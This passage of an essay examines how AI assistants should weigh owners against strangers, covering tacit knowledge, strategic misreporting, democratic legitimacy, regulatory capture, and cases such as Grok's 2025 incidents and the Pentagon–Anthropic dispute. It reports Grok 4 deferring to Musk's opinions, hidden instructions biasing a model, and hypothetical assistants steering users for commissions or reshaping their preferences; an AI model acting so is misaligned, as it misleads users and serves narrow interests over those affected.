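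Knowledge could also move in the opposite direction. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb discusses the chapter and points out that a franchise's headquarters also has tacit knowledge, for instance about marketing and supply chains. A café owner who could get this from AI might no longer need the franchise. Goldfarb also questions whether a model of a firm supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism. One reason for doubt is that companies plan using prices from outside. In *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, Davidson (2024) uses this argument, which he takes from the economist Murray Rothbard, to explain why a large corporation can plan successfully when a country can't.

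The model measures success by a single total, the surplus that the managers and headquarters share, and leaves out other people's welfare. It can be used to predict when knowledge will move to the center, but not to decide how the center should weigh the people it then knows about, which an impartial assistant would also need to know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do worry about the effects on other people. They warn that large firms can lobby more effectively, and that firms whose AI selects the news and answers searches become gatekeepers of public debate. They add that people may take less part in politics if AI gives them less reason to study. The two write that how dangerous this is depends on whether the powerful are accountable.

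### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Some people inside the AI industry side with Hayek. The company Thinking Machines said in July 2026 that central planning fails because of the nature of knowledge, not a lack of intelligence, according to a newspaper report that DBx (2026) quotes. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* develops the argument with the example of a bank manager meeting a local business owner about a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and her memory of earlier meetings, but she couldn't list these cues, just as a pianist couldn't state the angle of each finger.

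The Cosmos Institute essay acknowledges that driving once seemed to require this kind of knowledge too. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who made tacit knowledge famous, used driving as an example, and cars now drive themselves. The essay replies that driving is about movement through space, while the bank manager interprets what people mean, and that more processing power would not remove this difference. That distinction may not hold, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite systems that learned experienced workers' habits from transcripts without anyone first writing the habits down. A bank would also care more about whether a model predicted which loans would go bad, which the bank could check, than about how the model reached its judgment. The essay offers no such test, so it doesn't show that the manager's different way of knowing things is better.

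The essay is more convincing about what goes into the data. Somebody decided to keep a transcript of the meeting but no record of the handshake, and a model can't learn from the handshake if it left no trace. More cameras and microphones would reduce this problem but would also considerably reduce privacy. The essay also objects that a reward function can't evaluate its own weights. That is true of a bare formula like the weighted sum, which can't assess whether Ben should count for more. A language model can at least discuss the question, though somebody still has to judge its answer.

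Davidson borrows another example from the economist Lynne Kiesling. Most people couldn't say what they would pay for a can of sparkling water if asked out of the blue. They find out when they have just walked five miles in the heat and see one for $1.49. Davidson concludes that AI can't have this knowledge because it works before the choice is made and outside the market. That may be true of a planning computer in the capital, but an assistant on Ana's phone would have information about the walk, the heat and the price, and could ask her if she was thirsty, so a machine can fill the role of Hayek's "man on the spot". Such a machine has much more information about its owner than about strangers, unless their assistants share theirs.

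### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Cosmos Institute's other argument is about entrepreneurs. Its essay retells a story by the economist Israel Kirzner, in which a mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child. The toy is marbles in a clear container, which she could have made at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but lacked the alertness to use them. The essay also describes how Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979, although Sony kept finding no demand in its surveys for a tape player that couldn't record, and how people came to want one partly because it existed.

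Davidson also claims that AI is "backward looking" because it learns from records of the past. He supports this with a 2023 finding that language models couldn't generalize beyond their training data, but those models are now several generations old. Entrepreneurs also have only the past to learn from. Morita noticed people taking large stereos to the beach, and an AI system could notice the same thing and propose a smaller one. In neither case would the observation guarantee that people would buy it. AI can produce many more such guesses and discard the bad ones faster, but finding out whether an evening skin clinic would attract patients still means opening one and risking money.

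Independent attempts can be useful even when all the participants are AI models. Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* compared three ways of using models on 15 tasks. A strong model working alone scored 7.2 out of 10 and cost $1.69. Models that bid against each other for tasks, where another could try if the first failed, also scored 7.2 and cost $1.34. A hub that divided the work among other models scored 6.7 and cost $5.33. The bidders did best on reasoning problems, where a second try often helped, and the lone model did best on coding. The test was tiny, and its models have since been replaced by newer ones. The bidders were also bad at judging their own abilities, which is why *MarketBench* (2026) recommends checking agents' bids against central records of their past performance.

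AI could also reduce the supply of new knowledge. The MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarizes a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which people who learn something for their own purposes also add to what everybody knows. If AI agents give people less reason to learn, this shared knowledge may shrink and could eventually collapse. That would hurt both impartial and owner-weighted assistants, because both rely on it.

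### Reasons to exaggerate

An AI system that could collect and use everything people told it would still depend on them to tell the truth. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* observes that people lied to Soviet planners about what resources they had and what they could produce, and that mathematics has no good remedy for this.

An assistant that weighs needs also gives people a reason to exaggerate them. Suppose the clinics give their slots to the patients who report the greatest need on a scale from 0 to 10. Ana's honest answer is 3, which won't get her a slot, so she says 8. Other patients do the same, and soon almost everybody reports 10 and the honest patients wait longest. AI can check some of these claims. A photograph may show whether a mole looks dangerous, and records show how long somebody has waited. Fear is harder to verify, and if the system inferred it from behavior,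 people would have a reason to act frightened.

Normalization prevents people from inflating their whole scale, but they can still lie about how much they like the options in the middle. Suppose Ann and Ben share an assistant that chooses a day for dinner by adding their normalized scores.

| Day | Ann's true score | Ben's score | Total | Ann's false score | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
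| Tuesday | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By pretending to dislike Tuesday, Ann gets Monday. She gains 0.1 and Ben loses 0.5.

A cleverer formula wouldn't solve this in general. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that choose one option from people's reports without using chance. It applies when at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order. If nobody can ever do better by lying under such a rule, whatever the others report, then the rule must be a dictatorship that always gives one particular person their favorite among the options that can win. Gibbard's version covers numerical scores as well as rankings.

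An assistant that serves only Ana is a dictatorship in this sense, so she has no reason to lie to it. This is an advantage of owner-weighted assistants, although they may still bluff when they bargain with each other. A designer can also avoid the theorem's result in some cases. With only two options, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. The same is true if a family sets its thermostat to the median of their favorite temperatures, provided each member minds a temperature more the further it is from their favorite. Picking one person at random to decide also gives nobody a reason to lie, but it ignores everyone else.

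Payments can do more to encourage honest reports. A Groves mechanism charges each person for the effect their report has on everyone else. Suppose a slot is worth $50 to Ben, $30 to Ana and $20 to a third patient. Ben gets it and pays $30, the value Ana loses. If Ana had claimed it was worth $60 to her, she would have won it but paid $50 for something worth $30 to her. Ben can't lower his price by bidding less, because the price depends on Ana's bid. Honesty is everyone's best policy, at least if they don't collude and if having more or less money wouldn't change what the slot is worth to them.

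However, the bids are amounts of money, and Ana may bid less than Ben only because she is poorer. A designer could double her bid before comparing it with his. She would then win and pay $25, the lowest bid that would have beaten him. She would still do best to bid honestly, but the designer couldn't base the factor of two on Ana's own account of her need, or she would exaggerate that instead. Tax records might show that she is poor, but they wouldn't show how much a dollar's worth of relief to her should count.

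Penalties for exaggeration are another possibility. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* describes an experiment on reporting in which liars did worse on average than people who told the truth, but notes that this shows only that the chosen penalties deterred one pattern of lying. A clinic could also give every patient, rich or poor, three "urgent" requests a year, and most people would save theirs for when they mattered. This would reveal whether Ana needs a doctor more today than next month, but not whether she needs one more than Ben does, because giving everyone three requests is again a form of normalization, applied to requests instead of scores.

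### What perfect knowledge would leave open

Suppose a machine knew everyone's preferences perfectly and nobody could deceive it. It would know how Ann and Ben would choose between any two gambles, but it still wouldn't have a value for k, because those choices don't fix a common unit. *Beyond Preferences* says that comparing people's gains and losses needs a further moral justification, which utility theory can't supply.

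A machine might know more about people than their preferences. If it could somehow measure how intensely people feel, it might refute the caste member in Robbins's example. But people could still disagree about whether relief for someone badly off should count for more than equal relief for someone comfortable, and they could not settle this by reading Ann's or Ben's mind.

Better facts would often make such disagreements matter less. *Beyond Preferences* gives the example of one person who would find a mask inconvenient and another who would become severely ill without it. Almost any reasonable weights favor the mask. If an assistant could tell which patients waiting for a dermatologist had a dangerous mole, many hard cases would become easy in the same way, though close ones would still depend on the weights.

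Preferences also change, sometimes because of the system trying to satisfy them. An assistant that knows exactly what Ana wants today might still find it easier to make her want less tomorrow. *Beyond Preferences* points out that preferences shaped by oppressive or addictive surroundings need not be better informed than the old ones. Even if the assistant knew both the earlier and the later preferences perfectly, somebody would still have to decide which it should serve.

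The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, a pioneer of linear programming, faced a version of this problem with ordinary goods. He avoided deciding how many diapers a bedsheet was worth by assuming that planners had already fixed the proportions of everything they wanted. His method worked out how to produce as much as possible in those proportions, but somebody still had to choose them.

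## Who has the authority to set the weights

Suppose the company behind Ana's assistant decides that its assistants will hold no more than one clinic appointment per patient, and tells nobody. Waiting times fall. Months later a newspaper notices the change and commissions a poll, which finds that 85 percent of the public approve. Even so, nobody outside the company had any say in the weights.

According to premise 5, the company lacked the right to impose the weights, even if they were good. If a neighbor repaints your front door in exactly the color you would have picked, you could still fairly tell him it wasn't his to paint. Legitimacy can also exist without quality, as when an elected parliament passes a foolish law.

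The company could answer that its customers chose the product and can leave. That is a reasonable answer to Ana, but not to the patients waiting behind her, who are not customers and never agreed to the rule. They happen to benefit from it, but they would have had no say in a harmful rule either.

### Power and permission

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as one-way control. A has power over B if A can shape B's prospects, options or attitudes and B can't do the same to A. Lazar doesn't think power is always bad, since it can protect the weak from the strong. But it exposes B to the risk of wrongful interference, it makes the two of them unequal, and a community under A's power isn't governing itself. So people with power over others have to show that they use it for good ends and in the right way, and that they are the right people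 to have it.

By Lazar's standards, the company would do well on ends but badly on procedure. He thinks people should know the rules in advance, see the reasons for a decision against them, be able to contest it, and ultimately be able to replace whoever made it. A patient who lost an appointment under the secret rule could do none of this. Lazar also assumes that the right to govern comes from democratic authorization. He denies that competence is enough, even in people who also follow proper procedures. He allows that a good enough end can justify acting without authority, but only if no less objectionable method would achieve about as much. Even then, some of the objection remains. The company had a less objectionable method available, because it could have asked people first.

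The authorization also has to be public. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to appoint 100 litter constables at random, secretly and without keeping a record. When one of them orders you to pick up a wrapper, you can't find out whether she has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any. Similarly, if an ordinary assistant's weight on strangers exists only as a tendency it learned from its labelers, voters can't check whether that is the weight they approved.

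These demands grow with an assistant's reach. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. An assistant with a few hundred owners hardly does that to a city's clinics. His example of concentrated power is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to help decide whom to detain before trial. People could once influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. Now the head of the company that makes COMPAS could do it by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. A company whose assistants made most of a country's medical bookings would be in a similar position, even if each booking mattered little.

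Some people would still prefer shorter waits to a vote. Baum and Steingrüber (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, contrast democratic approaches with "epistocratic" ones, which leave the choice to experts on moral questions. If democracy were justified only by producing better results, that justification would fail whenever a company produced better ones. This is one reason Wielinga and Buijsman, in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, prefer a justification based on how people stand in relation to one another. Leaving the choice to experts is also difficult in practice, because people who disagree about welfare weights will probably disagree about who the experts are.

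### Principles people could accept

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that building a single moral theory into AI, even a true one, would impose it on people who reject it. He proposes looking instead for principles that people with different values could all accept as fair, and he considers three ways of finding them.

One option is to rely on human rights, which people in many traditions accept for their own reasons. The rights with the widest support forbid things such as violence, so they don't determine how many appointments an assistant should hold. A right to health care would be more relevant, but Gabriel notes that such positive rights have much less support worldwide. Codes of AI ethics have a similar weakness. A review of 84 of them found that they converged on principles such as fairness and transparency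 but differed on what these meant. Private companies produced the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society or their own moral beliefs. He thinks these people might require AI to do the most for the worst-off. Applied worldwide, a strong version of this principle would bring back Russell's Somalia problem, because an assistant would have to benefit the world's poorest people to count as aligned.

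Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI* describes five studies in which researchers tried a version of the veil on 2,508 participants. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* explains that the veil stops people from choosing a principle because it favors them. Participants who didn't know their position more often wanted an AI assistant to help the worst-off members of a group instead of raising the group's total. This is useful evidence about what people consider fair when they can't favor themselves, but it doesn't give a company permission to act on their answers.

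Voting could supply that permission. Gabriel says a vote can show both that a principle is justified and that people have actively endorsed it, and that this makes the principle binding in a way it otherwise wouldn't be. The secret one-slot rule lacks this endorsement, because approving of a decision afterwards isn't the same as making it. He admits that voting raises further questions, such as whether individuals or states should vote and by what method. Like Lazar, he thinks less powerful systems may not need this kind of legitimacy.

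Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, give more attention to the people an AI system affects. They argue that two popular goals for AI, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance when several parties are involved. They also argue that neither goal takes seriously the need to justify a system's conduct to everyone it affects. An assistant that did exactly what Ana intended would still owe the other patients a justification. For Gabriel and Keeling, the justification is that the assistant follows principles produced by a fair process. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives a similar answer on who should write the rules for weighing different parties' claims, but it expresses only a hope that fairer and more participatory processes will develop.

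LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a fair process would solve only part of the problem. LaCroix separates "shareholders", who build, sell, regulate or use a system, from "stakeholders", whom it affects. Ana is a shareholder, and the patients behind her are stakeholders. A fair process can reduce conflict over whose interests count, but the system may still pursue a poor substitute for the agreed goal, and the people who agreed on it may be unable to tell. Suppose the public voted to count a stranger's delay at half the weight of the owner's convenience. The company would still have to turn that weight into training data, and voters would have to trust the result.

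LaCroix therefore treats alignment as continuing governance, with regulators, audits, incident reports and ways for affected people to contest decisions. He also claims that nobody can measure misalignment for sufficiently complex goals, even in principle. That may be true of a goal like "benefit humanity", but an auditor could count how many appointments the assistants hold and cancel. The public can supervise a narrow rule more easily than a general instruction to weigh everyone's welfare.

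### What happened when companies asked

AI companies have tried consulting the public. In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for an AI model and suggest their own. The sample was meant to resemble the country's adults. Participants used Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote and identifies statements with support in every group. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

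The researchers combined and reworded the popular statements into a constitution, then trained a small model on it. About half of the ideas in this constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The model was about as capable as one trained on the company's version, and it showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. But participants split on a statement that AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and on an opposing statement that put individual liberty first, so the researchers left both out. Anthropic kept the final say over its products. It later added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

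OpenAI's Democratic Inputs program, also from 2023, gave ten teams $100,000 each to design methods of consultation. For *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the results and interviewed some of the teams. OpenAI wanted methods that could work online with at least 500 people, and most teams built something like Polis. One team used a chatbot to interview people about how ChatGPT should answer questions on subjects such as abortion, then turned their answers into "value cards" for participants to vote on. OpenAI treated the projects as pilots and didn't commit to following their results.

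Moats and Ganguly argue that every method of consultation favors some participants. At British hearings on nuclear power in the 1970s, the rules of evidence sidelined activists who wanted to argue about cost instead of safety. One of OpenAI's teams tried two voting methods with disabled Americans and with people from poorer countries. Participants' satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two methods, but it did differ between people who trusted AI and people who distrusted it. OpenAI noted that people who were anxious about AI may have been less willing to take part. A consultation run by chatbots could therefore miss some of the people with the strongest objections.

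In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec and used the disagreements to propose changes. The company made the final decision on these changes, adopting some and postponing or rejecting others.

These exercises gave the companies evidence about what people would accept, and some led to changes in a model or its rules. But they didn't give participants the power that Lazar thinks authorization requires, including the power to withdraw it. In a broader criticism summarized in MINT's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that neither crowdsourcing, RLHF nor constitutional AI makes an AI system's answers politically legitimate when reasonable people disagree about the moral question.

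The search for consensus, which Moats and Ganguly list among the program's unspoken assumptions, makes this worse. A process that keeps the statements everyone likes will drop most statements about whose interests should give way, because those divide people. The assistant still has to do something when Ana's interests conflict with a stranger's, so the company's staff end up deciding the question that divided the public.

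### One assistant in many countries

A sample of 1,000 Americans can't represent users elsewhere. In a worldwide sample of the same size, drawn in proportion to population, only about 40 people would be American. Even a perfect sample of users would leave out people who have no assistant but wait in the same lines as those who do.

Letting each country choose its own weights would solve part of the problem. The patients competing for Ana's appointment all live near her, so her city or country could reasonably make the rule. This would work less well if assistants in 40 countries were all trying to buy the same scarce drug, because each country would have a reason to favor its own patients. Gabriel adds that local support can't justify everything, because some societies support practices that oppress people. But a global body that overruled those societies would also need the authority to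 do so.

A company could make its consultations more binding by promising in advance to follow the result, letting an independent body run the vote, and repeating the vote every few years. But the public would have only influence, not control, unless a law or an enforceable contract prevented the company from dropping the promise when keeping it became expensive.

### The dispute of November 2026

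A public argument about handing decisions to AI broke out on November 25, 2026, when the news site Axios published a report about Anthropic. In *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision*, Mills (2026) wrote that, according to people familiar with internal discussions, some of the company's employees had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also described an old product slide, made public in a lawsuit, that presented Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

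Mills quoted Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said earlier in the month that he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but also that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

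Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Axios stood by its report.

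Amodei's main complaint was that the report had confused governing society with completing a task. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). He said some uses might have to slow down or stop, for example to give people time to adapt to job losses. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they build. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed about the slogans.

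Castro suggests that the executives may disagree less than their language implies, and their stated positions support this. Altman has also called it a terrible idea to gradually hand society's future over to AI. Amodei's position doesn't establish what Anthropic's employees believe.

Amodei's distinction works well for designing a drug but less well for tasks that require choosing between people. Booking a dermatologist is a task, but if every assistant in a city follows the same rule about held appointments, that rule helps decide who sees a doctor first. A company could come to govern the clinics, in Lazar's sense, through individual bookings.

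Wang's and Altman's statements about keeping humans in control also leave open which humans should have that control. If an engineer at Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic sets an assistant's weights, a human controls the machine, but the patients in line still have no say. The dispute was mostly about whether people or machines should rule, while premise 5 is also about some people ruling over others.

### Amodei's economy of AI systems

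Mills also cited Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In it, Amodei asks how people will support themselves once AI is so capable and cheap that most of them can no longer earn a living by working. He expects today's economic arrangements to stop making sense at that point. He says a large basic income might be part of the answer. He also mentions the possibility of a capitalist economy of AI systems, which would give resources to humans according to what the systems thought it made sense to reward, based on judgment "ultimately derived from human values".

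Amodei presents this as one of several possibilities, not a plan. He writes that all of them have many possible problems and that only experiments could show whether they make sense. He adds that people may have to fight to avoid exploitative outcomes. Elsewhere in the essay, he says he isn't suggesting that AI should literally replace judges.

The passage still shows what premise 5 is about, because such a system would decide how much nearly everyone had to live on. Deriving the weights from human values wouldn't give anybody the right to impose them. Suppose the system paid a violinist twice as much as a man who looked after his sick mother. The carer might accept that the judgment came from human values and still ask whose values they were, who had checked the derivation, and how he could get the decision changed.

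Amodei calls for a broad public conversation about how to organize such an economy, but he doesn't say who would make the final decision. The idea could fit his position of November 2026 if a legislature set up the system, published its rules and kept the power to change them. Without those conditions, AI systems would govern people through their incomes, which is hard to reconcile with his rejection of governance by AI.

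### Weights that voters can change

Defenders of impartial assistants can point out that democracies already set priorities between people. Parliaments decide how much more tax the rich should pay. Public bodies decide which patients get donated organs, and some governments publish weights that value an extra dollar for a poor person more than one for a rich person. If nobody could legitimately make such judgments, most public policy would be illegitimate, which few critics of impartial assistants would accept.

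The critics can reply that voters who dislike a government's taxes can elect another party, while the patients in Ana's city can't vote out the head of an AI company. This reply is strong against a company that acts alone. In Lazar's terms, officials hold power over citizens, but citizens can take it back, which restores some equality between them.

Elections, however, give voters little control over particular rules. A voter chooses a party for dozens of reasons and may never hear about a rule for allocating donor hearts. Many judges and regulators aren't elected, though they answer to laws that elected people can change. Permanent minorities can be outvoted every time, and foreigners can't vote. Democratic authority is a matter of degree, and a company that publishes its rules, accepts outside audits and obeys regulators has more of it than one that does none of these.

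Competition between companies is a poor substitute for elections here because the strangers affected by Ana's assistant can't replace it if it is too selfish. Only Ana can switch to another assistant, and she may do so because hers is too generous to them.

A legislature or city council could set the rule itself. A majority would only have to agree on the maximum number of appointments an assistant may hold, not on Hayek's complete ranking of needs. Premise 5 is therefore a good objection to a company choosing the weights on its own, but it doesn't show that nobody could have the right to choose them.

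The public would also have to be able to reverse its decision. Suppose the council allows each patient to hold two appointments, waiting times barely improve, and the opposition wins the next election by promising a limit of one. Every assistant in the city would have to follow the new limit from the day it took effect, whatever weights its maker had trained into it, because otherwise the election would have changed nothing for the people waiting.

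## How control of the weights could be captured

A council that can limit how many appointments an assistant may hold can also grant exceptions. A chain of skin clinics, or an airline whose pilots need quick medical checks, might ask for one. According to premise 6, somebody will bend such a rule to serve a narrow interest. This could also happen inside a company that sets the weights itself.

### Why small groups often win

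Discussions of regulatory capture usually start with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), an article by the economist George Stigler. He argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in the article, though people now use it to name his idea. His idea belongs to public choice theory, which assumes that voters and officials follow their own interests much as people do in markets. Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the point that compact groups find it easier to act together (ProMarket, 2021).

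Suppose the clinic chain persuades a developer to give the chain's existing patients a slightly higher weight, on the grounds that people do better if they keep the same doctor. The chain gains $2 million a year. Half a million other patients lose an average of $5 each through longer waits, or $2.5 million in total. The change does more harm than good, but the chain could spend $1 million lobbying for it and still make a profit. A patient who spent an afternoon finding out about it would lose more than $5 worth of time. If she got it reversed, she would recover her $5 and everyone else would benefit without having helped, so each patient has a reason to leave the work to somebody else.

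Stigler thought elections did little to correct this, partly because voters know little about most issues. A politician who refuses favors to ten industries also makes ten well-funded enemies, while the people who each save a few dollars aren't grateful enough to put that politician in office.

He also explained why industries often prefer favorable rules to cash. American limits on oil imports cost the public at least $5 billion a year. Refiners could have asked for a subsidy instead, but they would have had to share it with every new refinery. A higher weight would likewise appeal to the clinic chain because a new competitor would get no share of it.

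Some of Stigler's evidence is good. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railroads, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, weight limits tended to be stricter where railroads made short hauls, the kind they were losing to trucks, and looser where many farmers owned trucks. His figures on occupational licensing are weaker, and he admitted they were not robust. A fiftieth-anniversary article in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of his faults. Farmers were organized and often got their way against the railroads, so capture is a tendency that depends on who is organized.

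### Who might do the bending

If an assistant used an explicit table of weights, a group could capture it by getting somebody to raise the group's weight from 1 to 1.2, but anybody with access to the table could see the change. Most assistants have no such table. The weight they give strangers' interests comes from training text, labelers and written rules. A group that wanted more weight would have to influence the people who choose these, which is harder to do but also harder for outsiders to notice.

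The developer might skew the weights to please partners or paying customers, and whoever controls the developer might skew them too. Governments can influence the weights through law or their budgets. Organized groups can lobby any of these parties, and not necessarily out of greed. An association for people with a rare skin disease might sincerely believe that its members deserve priority, and might get more for them than an equally sick but unorganized group would get.

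### Grok in 2025

The best-known case of people inside a company changing what a model says about politics involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed the instruction. On May 14, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed another unauthorized change and promised to publish Grok's standing instructions and monitor it around the clock.

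In June Musk complained that Grok was parroting the traditional media and said he was working on it. By early July Grok's published instructions included a line against shying away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8 Grok posted praise of Hitler. xAI deleted posts, removed the line and apologized, attributing the episode to a faulty update that made Grok echo users' extremist posts. Days later, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. xAI said the model had inferred that it should match the company's views, and changed the instructions again.

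Only some of this was capture. The Hitler posts served no one's interests at xAI. The February instruction, whoever wrote it, protected the company's head and his political ally from criticism. Grok 4 deferred to Musk, though xAI says nobody had told it to. Outsiders caught all four problems quickly because the results were crude and public. They would have had much more trouble spotting a small bias in how an assistant chose between two patients.

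### Government rules on what models may say

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that applies to language models federal agencies buy. These models have to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into their answers unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them. The order's main example of a dogma to keep out is diversity, equity and inclusion. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model. In December 2025 the White House budget office gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, so new contracts should now include these terms.

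A government may reasonably refuse to pay for propaganda, but someone then has to decide what counts as neutral, and here that is an administration with strong views of its own. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology and of itself attempting "regulatory capture". Anthropic replied that it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024.

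Since August 15, 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that might incite subversion of state power or damage national unity. The same rules forbid discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age and several other traits. Under technical guidance from February 2024, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in one test set and no more than 5 percent of those in another, which must include questions about China's political system. A company therefore can't comply by making its model avoid politics. A similar national standard took effect in November 2025.

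This fits the definition of capture, even though it is done openly, because a ruling party is using the rules to protect its own position. A published rule can still serve a narrow interest if the people it harms can't change it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is harder to classify. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use". *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the only model-maker that had refused this standard. On February 27, 2026, after months of negotiation, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic Designated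 a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) notes that neither man cited any legal authority at the time.

Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, objected to Claude's values as well as the contract. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes him complaining of a "policy preference that is baked into the model" through its constitution. He thought this might leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and body armor, according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. The article adds that the supply-chain risk label normally goes to foreign adversaries and that no American company had received it before.

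Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California found that the designation under one statute was unconstitutional retaliation. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority feared "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation. The majority held that the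 Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI.

The statute covers the risk that somebody may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that this referred to hostile actors, but the majority decided that only the company's conduct mattered, not its motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had deliberate, deceptive subversion in mind. On the majority's reading, she wrote, any contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, takes her side in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

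The government's conduct weakened its case somewhat. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use Claude. On October 13 the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the court rehears the case.

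Each side can accuse the other of capture, and both accusations seem fair. The Pentagon wanted something close to an owner-weighted assistant, which would serve its user within the law. Anthropic's restrictions also protected people outside the conversation, including Americans the military might watch. An unelected company had limited what the armed forces could do with a tool they relied on, and a government had used its buying power to punish that company for limits that protected its citizens. The ruling doesn't stop Anthropic from selling Claude with the same restrictions to everybody else, but it gives any developer that wants military contracts a reason to drop protections for outsiders.

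### What an owner can check

In all four cases, people with power over developers tried to shape general-purpose models, not impartial assistants. The same few developers would also make the models for owner-weighted assistants. A loyal assistant could steer Ana to clinics that pay its developer a commission. Even if Ana could set every welfare weight herself, somebody else would have trained the model.

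The critics can still argue that capture is easier to hide in an impartial assistant. Ana can partly check a loyal assistant, because she knows what time she wanted and what she paid, and she can give the same errand to a rival company's assistant and compare. If hers keeps choosing an expensive clinic across town, she will eventually wonder why. An impartial assistant might make the same choice for a good reason, such as leaving the nearer slot for a patient with a more dangerous mole, or because its developer has a deal with the clinic. Ana can't tell which without the other patients' records.

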